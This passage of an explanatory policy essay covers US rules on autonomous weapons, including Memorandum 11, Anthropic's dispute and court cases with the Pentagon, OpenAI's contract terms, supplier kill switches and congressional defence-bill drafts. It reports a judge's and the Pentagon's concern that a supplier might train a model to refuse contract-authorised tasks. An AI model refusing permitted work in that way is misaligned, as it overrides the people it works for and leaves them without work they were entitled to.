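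Unlike the Pentagon's Governable principle, this definition is not limited to unintended behaviour, so it could cover calling off a munition that is working as designed. But it does not guarantee that anyone will be able to do so in time.

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system on which troops rely. The approval condition may apply only to modifications, in which case a company could not hold a disabling switch even with the Pentagon's consent. If it applies to the whole list, a company could keep a switch that works only when the government agrees. On either reading, the order restricts companies and adversaries, so the military can still give its own operators an abort command.

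Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability. Critics found it vague about who would check the military's use of AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that Trump promised "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it.

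### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion that gives these details.

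On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept this term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The government more often applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

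The Pentagon's best argument is that it depends on these systems in combat. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If a supplier could withhold or alter such a system because it disagreed with a mission, unelected executives would have a say in military operations, whereas missile manufacturers do not get to approve targets. If every AI company set its own restrictions, a commander would also have to work out which model was available for which task, perhaps during a battle. The restrictions could be hard to interpret too, since governments do not agree on what "fully autonomous" means.

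Anthropic's first argument concerns reliability. In a public statement on February 26, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. A company that believes its product is unfit for a use has good reason not to sell it for that use, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier. "Any lawful use" is also a broad term, because neither American law nor the directive prohibits weapons that select their own targets.

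In a March 2026 court filing by one of its executives, Anthropic also denied that it could disable or alter Claude once the model was running on military systems. The executive stated that the company needed the government's approval to install an update. If so, Anthropic had set limits on how the military could use Claude but could not stop it during an operation. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic would still train the next version, and might train it to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

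### What the courts decided

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation illegal. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

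On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

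Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. That prediction has thin support, since it rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

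These rulings concern procurement law and retaliation. They do not settle whether a weapon needs human supervision or whether it is wise to let a supplier decide that. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy a model for autonomous weapons from a company that set no such limits.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, within days of Anthropic's refusal. The terms OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those policies as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive issued later would not loosen the contract's limits.

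The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, so an OpenAI model could arguably select targets for a weapon that had passed senior review without violating the exception for autonomous weapons.

OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with safety controls that it runs itself. This condition probably restricts weapons more, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of munitions that must search for targets on their own when enemy jamming cuts off communications. It would not stop a remote system from choosing targets and sending them to a munition before launch.

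But a company that runs a model for the military can usually turn it off. OpenAI's arrangement therefore seems hard to reconcile with Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three months later. The Pentagon could solve this by moving the models to servers it controls, but OpenAI would then lose some of its ability to enforce its limits.

### Should a supplier hold the switch?

A supplier's power over a model depends on where the model runs. The supplier can cut off access within seconds if the model runs on its own servers, but may be able to influence it only through updates if it runs on the military's computers. Once a munition carrying the software is launched, the supplier normally cannot reach the software.

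A switch that let the software supplier turn off a weapon's model would do little to protect people near a target. Suppose a bus stops beside a tank two minutes before a munition is due to hit the tank. The operator may see the bus, but the supplier almost certainly won't. The supplier could only shut down the model for every unit using it, including a ship's crew that needs it to track incoming missiles. An enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could do the same.

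Memorandum 11 is therefore right to keep this power away from suppliers. But a supplier's engineers may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, such as an update that makes the software mistake ambulances for military trucks. If they cannot disable the software, it will keep running until the Pentagon acts on their warning. Contracts could require companies to report such faults within hours and name an officer with the authority to suspend the software. The memorandum neither prohibits nor requires such terms.

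A contract can also limit how the military uses a company's model without giving the company the power to switch it off. Such a limit is better than nothing if no law or policy restricts that use, but it covers only one company's product, and the company may never learn how the military used the product in a classified operation. The Pentagon can also negotiate the limit away or change suppliers. People who live near a battlefield need a rule that applies to the weapon regardless of who wrote its software.

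### What Congress has asked so far

Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives senior review of a weapon. LawAI, a legal research group, lists this requirement among the act's notable provisions on AI. Because the Pentagon has 30 days to report, Congress might not learn of a waiver granted on March 1 until March 31, when troops could already have been using the weapon for weeks. The section does not require notice of a weapon that a military service has classified as semi-autonomous, because such a weapon needs no waiver.

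Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed Memorandum 11. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried update of the directive would weaken safeguards, and asked six sets of questions, with answers due by June 26:

- How will the new directive prevent attacks on American troops, including attacks based on an AI system's recommendations?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and access abroad?
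- How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy could trick a weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians?
- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often?
- Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have staff for this?

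Gallego wrote that the 2023 directive ensures weapons "allow for termination". This is true only in the sense that some weapons must end an engagement themselves or seek operator input if they cannot stay within their limits. He did not directly ask whether an operator must be able to stop an attack.

NOTUS reported the following week that Hegseth's office had not yet replied to Gallego. A defence official told the outlet that, according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the directive, which permits weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision. A clearer rule would help the Pentagon as well as Congress if officials cannot describe the current one accurately.

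### The Senate draft and the House text

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further than Gallego's letter in its draft of the defence act for 2027, which it finished on June 10. The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Arms Control Association reports that it would also require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
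- include methods for intervention or termination;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Phalanx gun would probably pass, because its crew is on board and can watch it and shut it down. A munition without a radio link that searches a valley for tanks would probably fail, because nobody could supervise it or take control. Senior officials could approve that munition under the current directive. The phrase "intervention or termination" might allow a weapon to stop itself, but the weapon would still have to meet the separate requirement for supervision.

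Jamming can cut a munition's link to its operator near the target, even if the link worked when the munition left the factory. A link that often fails in combat could still satisfy the requirement to "include" a means of intervention. Congress would need to specify whether a munition that loses its link must break off or may finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen.

The draft also forbids the military from using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft does not define an appropriate level, so the main weakness of the directive's wording would carry over into law.

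Most of the language in these provisions came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but it leaves the department far more discretion over how to address them. The Pentagon could comply by considering manual fail-safes, even if it decided not to require them.

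The House passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on July 22. The next day, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its own bill (BillTrack50, 2026). On December 8, the leaders of the Senate committee released a negotiated text based on the committee's draft and the House bill (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and that some differences remained.

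The 2027 act was not yet law on December 8. The committee's announcement does not mention whether negotiators kept the requirements for supervision and intervention. The June draft shows what one committee supported, but it does not create a legal duty.

### What a statute would change

| | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | A supplier's contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
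| Who can change the rule? | The secretary of defense | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The Pentagon and the company |
| Which systems does it cover? | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with some exclusions | Autonomous weapons and military AI | That company's products |
| Must an operator be able to step in? | No general duty | Yes, through supervision and a means of intervention or termination | Only if the contract requires it |
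| Who checks compliance? | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress | The company, as far as it can see how the military uses the product |

The greatest practical difference is that a statute is harder to undo. Hegseth could issue a new directive tomorrow with no requirement to let operators step in, and Congress might not receive notice of the change for up to 30 days. If the Senate's requirements became law, he could not remove them by rewriting the directive, and the Pentagon could waive them only if the statute allowed it.

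Congress could also enforce its rules by restricting funds. The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would restrict travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, according to its section headings. The under secretary is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The travel restrictions do not concern autonomous weapons, but Congress could use the same method if the Pentagon failed to report on its reviews.

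A third change, in the committee's draft, would create a central repository for records of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Governments publish little about cases where an operator stopped a weapon just in time. If the Pentagon recorded these cases properly, Congress could compare how often operators catch mistakes on different weapons, and see whether supervision works better for a single loitering munition than for a swarm.

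Records of target selection would also help. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A stop button would not have prevented the strike if nobody knew the label was wrong. A record of where the label came from and who last checked it could help investigators find the error and keep it from causing another strike.

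But a statute would leave gaps. A defence act that binds only the Pentagon would not cover the Central Intelligence Agency. Victims of a strike abroad would still struggle to sue in an American court. A law that required human supervision without specifying how many weapons one person may supervise could leave operators too little time to intervene.

### The case for leaving the matter to the Pentagon

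Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Congress passes a defence act once a year and often leaves definitions in place for much longer, so a mistaken definition could ban a useful ship defence or exempt a dangerous drone for years. The Pentagon can revise its directive faster, and Memorandum 11 now requires it to review the directive annually.

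The Pentagon also has information that Congress cannot easily put in a public law. How long a munition should search for a target may depend on the enemy's jammers and the munition's classified error rate. If a law required every weapon to allow manual control, an enemy could learn from it exactly which link to attack. Such a law might also rule out weapons used against warships far out at sea, where no link works and few civilians are present.

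Military leaders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, because an unreliable one can kill the troops who launch it. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He also said the current directive was written to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force".

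These arguments make a convincing case for letting the Pentagon decide details such as search times and test methods, but a less convincing one against any minimum at all, since Congress could set one and let the Pentagon adjust the numbers. The case for trusting the Pentagon also depends on having people who can check its weapons. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut in funding for its operational testing office, which would test autonomous weapons under the Senate draft.

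Meanwhile, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to field these weapons faster. The officials in charge want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation, but in a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the officials wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If Congress also leaves the rules on supervision to the Pentagon, the secretary will decide whether a person must be able to stop these weapons, while also wanting them fielded quickly.
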